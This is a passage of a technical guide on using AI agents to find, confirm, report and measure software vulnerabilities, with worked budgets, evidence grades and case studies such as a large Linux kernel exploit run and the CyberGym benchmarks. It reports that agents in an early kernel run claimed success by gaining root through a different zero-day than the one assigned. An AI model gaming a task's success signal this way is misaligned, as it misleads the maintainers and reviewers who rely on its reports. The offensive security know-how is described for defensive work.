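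Zhang and colleagues claim that specialists working together will consistently outperform a single general model. Their article's evidence is the history of their own project, and they leave tests of individual modules to separate papers. They don't report how many false alarms reached maintainers. TitanCA's first phase examined one function at a time, so it would have had little chance of finding the gallery's restarting counter. The second phase began in March 2026 and gives the models more of the surrounding code.

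### Passing results from one method to another

Combining methods works better if each confirmed result changes the next search. Suppose the open-ended search has confirmed the restarting counter. The agent gives the fix to a variant search, which looks for other code that loads a saved key and finds that the gallery's backup tool also restarts its counter every night. Both programs load a saved key and set the counter to a constant, so the agent writes a static query for that pattern and checks that it flags both vulnerable versions and neither repaired one. The team can then run the query on every commit with almost no compute, instead of repeating the long reasoning that first found the mistake.

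The five overflows that some systems had merged in the AI Cyber Challenge were the same mistake repeated in one long function. Three systems similarly recognised the pattern and repaired instances for which they had no triggering input.

The variant search should start only from a confirmed flaw. IBM's agents rejected more than half of the findings they tried to reproduce, and a rule based on a false finding would generate more false findings each time it ran. Recording dismissals, such as the one for `make_cover`, also saves work, because later runs can skip the function until someone changes the code that makes it safe.

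A new intelligence report changes the order of work. If attackers are exploiting photo servers through the text stored in image files, the harness should move the gallery's decoder to the front of the queue and save the notes of any agent it interrupts. The report justifies checking the decoder sooner, but it isn't evidence that the decoder has a flaw.

Such reports can arrive before official lists do. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects threat reports from social media. The system picked up eight CVEs between 0.4 and 13.4 days before CISA added them to the KEV catalogue, though the lead was under two days for five of them. It produced 4,194 vulnerability reports in total and rated about 35% of them high priority. A harness that rearranged its work for each of those would struggle to finish its searches, so it should react only to reports about components or features that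 the gallery has.

### Dividing a budget of $5,000

Suppose the gallery team has $5,000 to audit the server and its libraries. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each method works in rounds, and the cost of a round includes the time a person spends checking its findings.

| Method | Cost of a round | Flaws the method could find | Share of remaining flaws found in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
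| Matching advisories | $200 | 4 | 100% |
| Checking known weakness classes | $400 | 5 | 60% |
| Searching for variants of past fixes | $500 | 4 | 50% |
| Open-ended reasoning | $1,000 | 10 | 20% |

If a method could find *N* flaws and each round finds a share *p* of those still left, then:

expected new flaws in round *k* = N × p × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

The first three rounds of open-ended reasoning find 2, 1.6 and 1.28 flaws on average. The number falls because each round has fewer flaws left to find. At every step, the team should run the round expected to find the most new flaws per dollar.

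| Round | Total spent | Expected new flaws | New flaws per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | $200 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Weakness classes, round 1 | $600 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Variants, round 1 | $1,100 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Weakness classes, round 2 | $1,500 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Open-ended, round 1 | $2,500 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Variants, round 2 | $3,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Open-ended, round 2 | $4,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Open-ended, round 3 | $5,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

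Splitting the budget among the methods finds about 16 of the 23 flaws. Spending it all on open-ended reasoning covers five rounds and finds 6.7 flaws. Any other method on its own finds at most five, because it soon runs out of flaws it can recognise.

This comparison favours the split because it assumes that no two methods can find the same flaw. Real methods overlap, by amounts discussed in the section on measurement. At the other extreme, if open-ended reasoning could find all 23 flaws and still found 20% of the remaining ones in each round, five rounds would find 15.5 flaws and the split would find 17. A team gains less from separate methods as general agents get better at recognising familiar mistakes, although the cheap methods would still find 11 flaws for the first $2,000.

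The team should stop searching when every remaining round would cost more per new flaw than the team is willing to pay. If its limit is $600 per flaw, it should stop after the second variant search, when it has spent $3,000 and found about 13 flaws. The next two rounds of open-ended reasoning would cost $625 and $781 per flaw, so the remaining $2,000 is better spent on repairs.

In practice, the team has to estimate these rates from its own results, and small counts are unreliable. If finds are independent, a round that should find 1.6 flaws on average will find none about 20% of the time. Two rounds in a row that should find 1.6 and 1.28 flaws will both find none about 6% of the time, so it makes sense to stop open-ended reasoning after two empty rounds rather than one. Matching advisories again is pointless until a new advisory appears, but it takes little enough compute to run every day.

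A newly confirmed flaw, a new release of the software or a better model can make a method worth using again. For example, if a search for variants of the new flaw costs $100 and finds 0.3 flaws on average, it finds three per $1,000. The team should run it before any more open-ended reasoning that finds fewer.

An intelligence report changes how much a flaw matters. Suppose a $500 search of the decoder has an even chance of finding a flaw that attackers are using. That averages one flaw per $1,000, fewer than any round in the table. But if the team considers such a flaw five times as important as an ordinary one, the search is worth five ordinary flaws per $1,000 and should come straight after the first check of weakness classes. The team should hold some money back so that it can act on late reports. Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, planned its spending similarly. According to Kim and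 colleagues, it set aside 20% of its computing budget for running costs and limited how fast each part of the system could use the models, so that no part could use up the capacity the others needed.

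## Confirming a finding and deciding what to report

A search that combines several methods produces a long list of candidates, including real flaws, misreadings of the code, duplicates and harmless bugs. The team has to decide which to fix and which to report to the maintainers of other projects, who may already have hundreds of reports waiting. To make that decision possible, the harness should record how strong the evidence is for each candidate.

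### Five grades of evidence

| Evidence, weakest first | What it adds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One model's verdict | A place in the code and a reason to look there | Models often flag safe code too |
| Agreement between runs | Random errors mostly drop out | A mistake the model makes every time survives |
| A second model argues against the claim and fails | A search for checks that would make the code safe | Both models may misread the code in the same way |
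| A reproduced fault | The program misbehaves, whatever any model thinks | An outsider may be unable to cause the same conditions |
| A demonstrated security impact | Someone gains something the rules forbid | The gain may come from a different flaw |

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a harness keeps a claim only if it appears in at least three of five independent runs. A false claim that the model makes in 30% of runs passes that vote about 16% of the time, so voting removes roughly half of such errors compared with a single run. A false claim made in 90% of runs passes 99% of the time. Voting also discards real flaws that are hard to see. A flaw that a model reports in 8% of runs, as o3 did with Heelan's ksmbd flaw, would pass only about once in 220 votes. Voting therefore suits low-cost screening for familiar mistakes better than open-ended search, where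 a valuable finding may appear in only one run.

The largest step in confirming a finding is from arguing that a bug exists to running code to test it. The engineer who committed OpenBSD's 27-year-old networking flaw in 1998 later built a workflow to see whether other models could find it. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he gives the workflow's rule as "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution."

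A reproduced fault isn't always a vulnerability. In the gallery's decoder, `read_camera_name` has no length check of its own, so a test that calls it directly with an overlong name will make AddressSanitizer report an overflow. But its only caller in the program rejects such names, so no photograph can cause the error. A test should therefore begin with something an outsider can do, which here means uploading a photograph.

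### A simulated attacker, then a real test

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a system that uses the last three grades in order. It first keeps only functions that outside input can reach, which cut eight open-source projects from 64,132 functions to 2,281. A model then judged 586 of these to be exposed to attack, and Claude Opus 4 flagged 376 as possibly vulnerable.

To filter out false alarms, the same model then plays a remote attacker who has a browser but no administrator account and no access to the server. It must try several approaches before giving up and note which step of each attempt fails. Early versions that tried only one approach often missed real problems. A finding counts only if exploiting it would harm someone other than the attacker. This left 190 findings. Common reasons for rejection were code that cleaned the input, a login requirement, and protections built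 into browsers.

Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a test for each of the 190 and ran it in an isolated container with a two-minute limit. If the test itself broke, the model could correct it up to three times.

| Result of the test | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 144 | 75.8% |
| Inconclusive | 24 | 12.6% |
| Not reproduced | 13 | 6.8% |
| The test never worked | 8 | 4.2% |
| Blocked | 1 | 0.5% |

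The share of real flaws among the 190 could be higher than 76%, because 32 tests were inconclusive. If all 32 concerned real flaws, the share would be 93%. The share could also be lower than 76%, because the model wrote both the test and the condition for success. A test that checks the wrong thing could print "confirmed", and there would be no independent detector to catch the error.

Korda and Evron tested only the findings that survived the simulated attack, so the filter may well have rejected real flaws, and how often it did is unknown. It rejected 25 of 28 findings in the cryptographic library OpenSSL, but its simulated attacker was limited to a browser, an odd choice for judging a library that many kinds of program use. Two platforms for automating work, Flowise and n8n, supplied 147 of the 190 findings, so the results mostly describe web applications of that kind. The whole trial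 cost $1,461, so a team could afford to repeat the filter with a different description of the attacker.

### Weakness classes without an automatic oracle

OpenAnt's tests reproduced 16 of 18 findings about reading or writing files outside the permitted folder, but only 2 of 6 about exhausting a server's resources. Resource exhaustion is harder to confirm because someone has to decide how much slowdown is too much, whereas access to a forbidden file is easy to recognise.

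AddressSanitizer can detect memory errors, and a command injection is visible when the program starts a process it shouldn't. In many other vulnerability classes, the program runs normally while breaking a rule that isn't built into any general tool. A test can still serve as an oracle if a person or a document supplies that rule first.

| Weakness | Stand-in for a detector | The rule someone must supply |
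|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check | Two test accounts, one asking for the other's data | Who may see what |
| Leak of private data | A marker planted in private data, and a search for it in replies to other users | Which data is private |
| Reused nonce | A log of every pair of key and counter | What the cipher requires |
| Excessive use of resources | A limit on time and memory for each request | What a request may reasonably cost |
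| Race condition | Repeated runs with a delay added at the suspected point | Which outcome is wrong |
| Departure from a protocol | The same messages sent to a second implementation | What the standard requires where the two differ |

For the gallery, a permission test creates two accounts, puts a photograph in the first account's private album and requests it from the second. If the server sends the picture, it has broken the rule. The test needs two controls. The owner's request must succeed, because otherwise a server that refuses everyone would pass, and so must a request from a friend with whom the owner has shared the album. Sending the picture to the second account would be correct on a site where every album is public, so the agent has to read the documentation or ask the developers before treating the result as a flaw.

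A stand-in can also be too easy to satisfy. The agents in *Beyond Static Guarantees* confirmed all 29 candidates in two classes concerning predictable random numbers. The paper notes that such a test often shows only that the code uses a generator unsuited to cryptography, which the agent that raised the candidate had already seen. The test has to show that the random value protects something, such as the gallery's password reset links. Predictable numbers do no harm if the gallery uses them to shuffle a slideshow.

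### "Not exploitable" and "could not be tested"

The same study ran two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, over 1,355 short Python samples to examine what conventional tools miss, and 654 samples produced no warnings. A small model, gpt-5.4-nano, proposed 394 candidate vulnerabilities in 235 of those 654. A second agent using the same model wrote tests for each candidate and ran them five times in isolated containers, requiring at least three runs to agree.

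| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 | 30.5% |
| Partly confirmed | 20 | 5.1% |
| Not triggered | 208 | 52.8% |
| Inconclusive | 46 | 11.7% |

The confirmed candidates were in 83 files, or 12.7% of those that had passed the static check. Including partly confirmed candidates raises the total to 95 files, or 14.5%. These figures measure the pipeline's yield, not the share of passing files that are vulnerable, because the agent never tested files in which the model suspected nothing. One collection of deliberately risky code supplied 106 of the 120 confirmations. In the only hand-curated collection, the agents confirmed just 2 of 37 candidates. Because one model both proposed and tested the candidates, some confirmations may repeat its own misunderstanding. The researchers suggest using a different family of models for the tests.

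The study's verdict on the 208 untriggered candidates means only that several attempts produced no evidence under those conditions, so it doesn't establish a false-alarm rate of 53%. Some of the 208 are surely false alarms, and others may be real flaws that the agent didn't know how to trigger. BUGSTONE-E2E left 382 findings similarly unresolved.

A harness should therefore use a different label for each situation. "Not exploitable" is a positive claim and needs a reason that someone can check, such as the line that converts `album_id` to a whole number before it reaches `make_cover`. "Tested without result" means a working test ran without triggering the suspected flaw, and the record should list what the agent tried. "Could not be tested" means the agent never got a valid test, perhaps because the program wouldn't build or the flaw needs unavailable hardware.

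Suppose an agent suspects that a friend can still open a private album for a moment after the owner stops sharing it. The live gallery runs as four processes, each of which may keep its own copy of the sharing list, but the agent's test copy runs as one. A thousand requests to the test copy all behave correctly, but a single process can't show a delay between processes. The agent should therefore label the finding "could not be tested" and note that it needs a retest on a copy with four processes. If the harness stored the result as "not exploitable", later runs would skip the code.

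### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel shows how these grades work at a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* gives the fullest account. OpenAI's security team ran the model on the latest kernel in mid-October 2026, using test machines that ran an ordinary desktop version of Linux. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November.

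The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. One group of agents picked out the parts that matter for security and that a user with few privileges can reach, which left about 7% to examine. A second group read that code and flagged 2,308 candidate vulnerabilities in 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each candidate in its own virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours.

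Another group tried to demonstrate a security impact for the most promising ones on machines with the usual protections switched on. It produced 291 demonstrations that leaked information and 1,169 of privilege escalation, in which an ordinary user gained root access, or full control of the machine. Many of the 1,169 shared underlying flaws, and grouping them left 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The system also wrote a patch for each.

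| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Candidates from reading the code | 2,308 |
| Reproduced by running it | 1,724 (74.7%) |
| Demonstrations of root access | 1,169 |
| Distinct privilege-escalation flaws | 948 |

The run cost $1,213,430 in model fees, or about $1,280 for each distinct flaw. These figures don't include the time people spent checking the results.

The reproduction rate is far above the 30% in IBM's BUGSTONE-E2E trial, though the programs, models and standards of proof differ. Not all of the 584 candidates that the agents failed to reproduce are false alarms. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, OpenAI blamed a mistaken analysis by the model for only 3% of the remaining findings, which would be about 18. If so, most of the rest belong under "could not be tested" or "tested without result".

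Demonstrating an impact did not show which flaw had caused it. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that in 20 of them the agent had gained root access through a different zero-day from the one it was assigned. This probably happened because root access was the visible sign of success and looks the same whichever flaw leads to it, so an agent that found an easier route could finish its task without using the assigned flaw.

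Those 20 were real vulnerabilities with the wrong explanation, so a maintainer who relied on the report would have fixed the wrong flaw. The assigned flaw would also have received a higher evidence grade than it deserved. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each demonstration uses the assigned flaw. A team can build a simple version of this check by patching only the assigned flaw and running the demonstration again. If the demonstration still works, it depends on something else. If it fails, the assigned flaw is more likely to be the cause, but the patch may have broken a fragile demonstration for unrelated reasons.

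Almost every figure in this account comes from OpenAI, including the counts at each stage, the 3%, the cost and the grouping of 1,169 demonstrations into 948 flaws. OpenAI also says a sample of 166 demonstrations contained ten techniques new to its researchers and to outside kernel experts it consulted, but it withheld the details for safety reasons. Outsiders can check the patches as they appear in the kernel's public history. When the work ended after ten days, maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws, 43 more had patches in a staging area, and people were publicly reporting or discussing 299.

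TechRadar takes those figures to mean that some of the flaws were not new. If the three groups don't overlap, 403 of the 948 were already known outside the project or became known during it, and it's unclear from the accounts how many of those OpenAI reported first. The total of 948 is best read as the number of flaws OpenAI says it demonstrated, and it may have been the first to find far fewer.

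In a smaller trial, the system produced 21 privilege-escalation demonstrations in 112 hours for $32,936 on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google reward programme with a hardened kernel that exposes less code. As a partial comparison, Google had accepted 26 from all entrants in 2026. OpenAI said its 21 would have earned about $1.5 million if Google had accepted them, but did not say that Google had accepted any.

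### Duplicates and severity

Running several methods produces duplicate findings. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes a search of hundreds of repositories with four pipelines and two models. Okta found that different pipelines tended to find different types of flaw, so it accepted the duplicates and the extra checking.

Crash locations are a poor guide to whether reports describe the same flaw. An overflow in `read_keywords` may crash the decoder at once on one run and, on another, damage a value that a different function uses later, so one flaw can produce two crash locations. Conversely, the five overflows that some systems merged in the AI Cyber Challenge were separate flaws that looked like one.

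A better test is to swap the patches. The agent applies the patch for finding A and runs the demonstration for finding B, then does the reverse. If each patch stops both demonstrations, the two findings probably share a cause. If only one does, someone has to read both explanations, because that patch may simply be broader. Switching off photo uploads altogether, for example, stops every demonstration that relies on them. Google's open-source reward programme followed a similar principle as of September 2025, giving one reward for each root cause however many reports described it.

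Severity depends on what an attacker needs and gains. Google's panel starts from the most dangerous attack it can think of, even if the reporter missed it, and may pay less for a flaw that needs unusual action by the victim or another bug that nobody has found yet. By that reasoning, the gallery's unquoted file name ranks first, because anyone with an account can run commands on the server. The restarting counter ranks lower, because an eavesdropper must record traffic around a dropped connection and learns only part of some messages. A report should state these conditions in words alongside the score, so that a maintainer who disagrees with the score can see where they disagree.

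How easily an agent can demonstrate a flaw doesn't indicate how severe it is. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, the classes of flaw that the agents confirmed most often mainly involved resource exhaustion and weak randomness, which are among the easiest to show at runtime and often do less damage.

People still make the final check in most serious projects. OpenAI's researchers review every exploit, patch and proposed severity before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. If they reviewed all 948 flaws within the ten days, they averaged about 95 a day, so either the team was large or each review was short. *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's initiative to repair open-source software, uses a pipeline built with the security company Trail of Bits. Models judge candidates, merge duplicates and discard likely false alarms, then engineers confirm the strongest candidates by hand.

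The patch needs as much checking as the finding. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program following ‘significant rise’ in AI* reports a test by the password company 1Password in which 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the application behaved, and only 26% were clean. Patches improved when the model had proper background on the program. An agent that proposes a repair should run the program's ordinary tests as well as the demonstration of the flaw, and try other ways to exploit the same flaw.

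### The load on maintainers

Someone at the other end has to read each report. If checking one takes *t* hours and a share *p* of them are real, then:

hours of checking per real flaw = t / p

If a maintainer spends half an hour checking each report, finding one real flaw takes an average of 40 minutes when 75% of the reports are real, and ten hours when 5% are. The person sending the false reports spends almost no time on them, since a model can write them in minutes.

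In March 2026, Google said it would require stronger proof for submissions to its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays researchers who find flaws in code that Google publishes. It complained of invented details about how to trigger a flaw and of bugs with little effect on security. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported this as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions, but in its quoted statement Google asks only for better evidence. InfoWorld's article of the same title gives two examples of such evidence, a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz or a patch that maintainers have merged.

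The proof requirement did not keep out invalid reports. On 1 October, Google announced on X that it had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in this programme, blaming a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about attacks on its software supply chain, such as ways to tamper with code before release, and the pause doesn't affect reports already sent. Some coverage wrongly described a halt to all submissions until the end of the year. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but gave no date for reopening. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* adds that the reward programme for Google Cloud may still take some product reports.

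The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their paid bug-reporting programme in January, and the Internet Bug Bounty paused new reports because of the volume of AI-assisted research, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel also suspended its programme but hasn't confirmed that AI reports were the reason.

Better reports don't remove the burden on maintainers, because a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a false one. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* describes the company's findings in curl, which received five CVE numbers in 2025, including three of the six in a single release. AISLE is praising its own product, but the CVE numbers are public, and they show that curl's maintainers were getting good AI reports as well as many worthless ones. Linux maintainers now struggle partly with the number of genuine flaws. Tom's Hardware quotes kernel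 maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", with a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release. According to TechRadar, Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update for March and 966 in September.

The pressure on maintainers may be easing. ITPro reported that on 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". A group of AI and cloud companies that includes Google, Anthropic and OpenAI has given $12.5 million for tools to help open-source maintainers sort reports. At the Linux community's suggestion, OpenAI first reported the most serious kernel flaws it had found instead of sending all 948 at once.

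### What the gallery team reports

Suppose the gallery team's search has left these candidates:

| Candidate | Best evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unquoted file name | A test shows the shell splitting the name | Repair first |
| Unchecked keywords, reported by three agents | AddressSanitizer stops the decoder on an uploaded photo | Merge the reports and repair |
| Restarting counter | The server uses a key and counter pair twice | Repair |
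| Overlong camera name | An overflow, but only when a test calls the function directly | Dismiss, and record the check that protects it |
| Album open after sharing ends | No valid test yet | Keep open and test with four processes |
| Second flaw in the archive library's newest release | AddressSanitizer reports an overflow on an archive uploaded to the test gallery | Report to the library's maintainers |

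The team can fix its own code on weaker evidence than it should have before asking others to act. Quoting a file name takes a few minutes, and the team loses little if the shell turns out to be harmless. A report to the library's maintainers takes up their time, and an incorrect one makes them less likely to read the next.

Before writing a report, the agent checks that the flaw is still present in the library's current development version and that nobody has reported it. The team then sends the report through the project's private channel for security problems, because posting it on a public bug tracker would reveal the flaw to attackers before a fix exists. Google's 2025 rules list what helps a maintainer assess a report quickly, including a demonstration that builds against a recent version, the crash output, the affected version and a realistic attack. Several pages of explanation from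 a model take time to read without adding evidence, and Google now prefers concise reports for Android and Chrome, with "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

A person on the gallery team should run the demonstration on a clean copy and be ready to answer questions, since the maintainers may not be able to reach the agent that wrote it. The team should state in the report that an agent found the flaw and which claims the person has checked. If the team includes a patch, it should list the tests the patch passed and leave the maintainers free to write their own patch.

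The two projects then agree when to publish. The library's maintainers have priority in describing the flaw and arranging its CVE number. The gallery can turn off album uploads while it waits, but it shouldn't give the reason in the commit, because every other user of the library still has the flaw.

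## Measuring what an agent finds and what it misses

The gallery team's agents confirmed three flaws in the gallery's own code. The team wants to know how many are left but can't work that out from the count alone. Finding three would be an excellent result if the program had four flaws, but a poor one if it had forty.

Counts are also a poor way to compare agents. Suppose one agent reports 100 flaws and another reports 25, but only 20 of each agent's reports are real. The longer list only adds 75 false reports for somebody to read. Checking the reports gives each agent's precision. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many flaws the program contains, and nobody knows that for software in real use.

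### Rolling a project back to an earlier version

A project's history offers a partial answer. The tester takes an old version of the program, lists the flaws that developers have fixed since, and counts how many the agent finds in the old code. If the gallery's developers have fixed 14 flaws that were already in version 3.0, and the agent finds six of them in that version, its recall on that test is 6/14, or 43%.

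The tester has to confirm that each flaw was already in the old version, since developers may have introduced it later. Checking whether the old source contains the lines that the fix replaced is usually enough. The agent's copy must not include later commits, because the fixes in them would reveal the flaws. The tester should also decide what counts as a match before seeing any reports, since a vague complaint about "unsafe parsing" could otherwise match almost anything.

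This method counts only flaws that somebody later found and fixed. Flaws that everyone has missed are probably harder to find, so an agent's recall over all the flaws in the program is probably lower than its measured recall. A report that matches no known fix isn't necessarily false, because it may describe a flaw that nobody else has found.

### Sixty-four flaws in wolfSSL

Wu and colleagues rolled the cryptographic library wolfSSL back to version 5.8.4 to compare BUGSTONE-E2E, their system that searches for mistakes recorded in past fixes, with three other systems. Their first list of answers had only nine flaws, taken from Anthropic's programme for disclosing its Mythos findings. With so few flaws, one extra find raises recall by 11 points, so the list could not reliably separate a good system from a mediocre one. The team therefore turned to the release notes of the next three versions,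 which name 68 CVEs, and located 64 of them in the old code.

| System | Model | Flaws found, of 64 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUGSTONE-E2E | gpt-5-mini | 33 | 52% |
| OpenAI's Codex security harness | GPT-5.5 | 22 | 34% |
| Anthropic's open-source "defending code" harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 23% |
| Visa's vulnerability harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5% |

Every system ran at its default settings. Anthropic's and Visa's harnesses used the same model, but one found five times as many flaws as the other. Both would have scored zero on the original list of nine.

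The table doesn't show how many findings each system reported. BUGSTONE-E2E reported 103 with one of the two models tested and 70 with the other. The Codex harness reported 52, and the other two systems reported at most 26 each. Anthropic's harness therefore matched 15 known flaws with at most 26 findings, so a team with little time to check findings might prefer it.

The matching rule also favors long lists. Wu and colleagues counted a flaw as found if a report named the file and function that the later fix changed. This rule agreed with earlier manual judgements in 59 of 63 cases, but it counts any report about the right function, even one that describes a different mistake. The list of answers is incomplete because it contains only flaws that wolfSSL's developers had disclosed by late June 2026 and omits any they fixed silently. The team cautions that the results are not a general ranking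 and that wolfSSL is a single C program, chosen because a list of answers existed.

The most useful result may be how little the systems' findings overlapped. Adding a second model, Kimi-K2.5, raised BUGSTONE-E2E's total from 33 to 35. The three other harnesses found another eight, for a combined total of 43. No configuration found the remaining 21, four of which are in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the systems could parse.

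One of the 21, CVE-2026-5446, is the same kind of mistake as the gallery's restarting counter. It allowed wolfSSL to reuse a nonce when encrypting with the ARIA-GCM cipher. BUGSTONE-E2E has no rule for it because there is no single faulty call to search for, but the other three harnesses don't use those rules and also missed it. It was one of the nine flaws from Anthropic's Mythos programme, so a search that uses agents can probably find such a flaw.

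### Ten identical runs on Pillow

A rollback result also depends on chance, because a language model can judge the same code differently from run to run. To measure this, Wu and colleagues rolled back Pillow, a Python image library, and scanned it ten times with gpt-5-mini. The steps before the model are deterministic, so every run gave the agents the same 8,115 candidates in the same batches.

Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the findings varied from run to run. Together, the runs reported 243 different places in the code, 56 of them in every run and 55 in only one. An average run reported about 55% of these places. If every place had that same chance of being reported in each run, fewer than one would have appeared in all ten runs and about one in exactly one run. Some findings are therefore nearly certain to come up, while others are borderline cases that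 the model reports only occasionally.

Nearly all the variation between runs came from the model reaching different verdicts on the same code. When a run lacked a finding that another run had made, the agent had examined the code and judged it safe in 97.6% of cases. When an agent judged several candidates in one batch, its verdicts on them tended to change together, which is a reason to keep batches small.

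Repetition brings in more findings, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On average, the second run added 32 places and the third added 18. Three runs covered 76% of the 243 and five covered 86%. To estimate how many more would eventually turn up, the team used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a series of surveys has missed:

estimated total = seen + ((m − 1) / m) × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

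Here *m* is the number of runs, Q₁ the number of places that appeared in exactly one run, and Q₂ the number that appeared in exactly two. If many places have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. The estimate was about 302, which implies that a little over 20 places appeared in exactly two runs. It covers every place this system would eventually report, whether or not they are real flaws, so it doesn't measure how many flaws Pillow has.

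### Misses that another run can repair

Pillow's developers fixed 21 known vulnerabilities after releasing the version tested. Only five of these were among the 8,115 candidates. Over ten runs, the agents flagged 243 places and reported four of the five at least once.

| Where the search lost the flaw | Flaws | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covered its weakness class | 8 | New rules, or a method that doesn't need them |
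| Never listed as a candidate for other reasons | 6 | Broader rules, or a different method |
| The filter discarded it | 2 | A more cautious filter |
| The agents judged it safe in all ten runs | 1 | A better model or more of the surrounding code |
| The agents reported it in at least one run | 4 | Repeated runs |

If *c* is the share of flaws that reach the model and *p* the chance that it recognises one of them in a single run, then:

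recall after *n* runs = c × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

For Pillow, *c* is 5/21, or 24%. A typical run reported one of the five, so *p* is about 0.2. The formula predicts a recall of about 5% after one run and 21% after ten, close to the actual 19%. A hundred more runs would not raise recall above 24%, because the model never receives the other 16 flaws. Raising that limit requires new knowledge or a different way of searching. On wolfSSL, a second model with the same rules added two flaws, while three harnesses without those rules added eight.

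A team can tell which kind of miss it has by checking the logs. Another run might help if the agent examined the flawed code and called it safe, but it won't help if no agent opened the function and a fixed rule decides which functions they open.

### Several cheap runs or one expensive run

A team could pay for a larger model instead of repeating runs with a small one. Wu and colleagues gave the same Pillow candidates to six other models, once each. The gpt-5-mini figures are averages over ten runs.

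| Model | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 134 | $161 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 125 | $71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 121 | $869 |
| GPT-5.5 | 127 | $900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | $575 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | $330 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, on the team's own hardware | 31 | No fee |

One gpt-5-mini run reported 78% of the findings that GPT-5.5 reported, about the same as the overlap between two gpt-5-mini runs. Ten gpt-5-mini runs together reported 97% to 99% of the findings from each of the three larger GPT-family runs. For the price of one GPT-5.5 run, the team could run gpt-5-mini five times and collect about 208 findings instead of 127.

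That is a strong case for cheap models only if the extra findings are real, and nobody tested them by running the program. The eight findings from Sonnet 4.6 could all be correct, or the model could have been too cautious. The task was also unusually narrow, since each agent only had to decide whether one piece of code broke one stated rule, so the results don't show that five cheap runs would beat an expensive one at open-ended search.

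### CyberGym and how much it tells the agent

Most published comparisons of models use a shared test instead of a rollback of one project. The best known is CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), built from 1,507 memory-safety flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found in 188 projects. The agent has to produce an input that triggers a given flaw. It succeeds only if the input sets off a memory-error detector in the version just before the fix and not in the version just after it.

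CyberGym has four levels, which differ in what the agent gets.

| Level | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable code only |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed |
| 3 | Also the fix and the repaired code |

The Level 1 description usually gives the flaw's type, approximate location and cause. An agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws at Level 1 and 3.5% at Level 0.

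In CyberGym's original evaluation, GPT-5 had the best Level 1 result, 22% on a subset of 300 flaws. By June 2026, the tracking site LLM Stats listed Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1%, GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.8%. The site marked all seven of its CyberGym scores as self-reported.

The leaderboard on CyberGym's website also ranks Level 1 results, so a score of 83% means that a model can usually reproduce a flaw from a description. This is useful for checking a report but is not the same as finding the flaw. The scores also omit false alarms, because an agent can keep submitting inputs until one works. They cover only flaws that a memory-error detector can recognise, mostly in C and C++, so failing to notice a missing permission check doesn't lower an agent's score.

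Small differences between high benchmark scores may mean little. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst found that some apparent failures came from the test itself, for example when a flaw's description didn't match its fix. The company argues that a gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work, and it wants tests to report the number of false alarms for each confirmed flaw.

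*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, removes the description and gives the agent only a project and the tools to build it. The agent must find a flaw, trigger it and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's tests. The benchmark has 920 tasks, and each run in the table had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes.

| Model | Found and patched some flaw | Patch also stopped the chosen flaw |
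|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% |

These models succeeded 83% to 87% of the time when they received a triggering input and its crash log and only had to write the patch, so finding the flaw was the hard part. The budget also mattered, since Opus 4.6 reached 62.6% and 26.2% with no cost limit.

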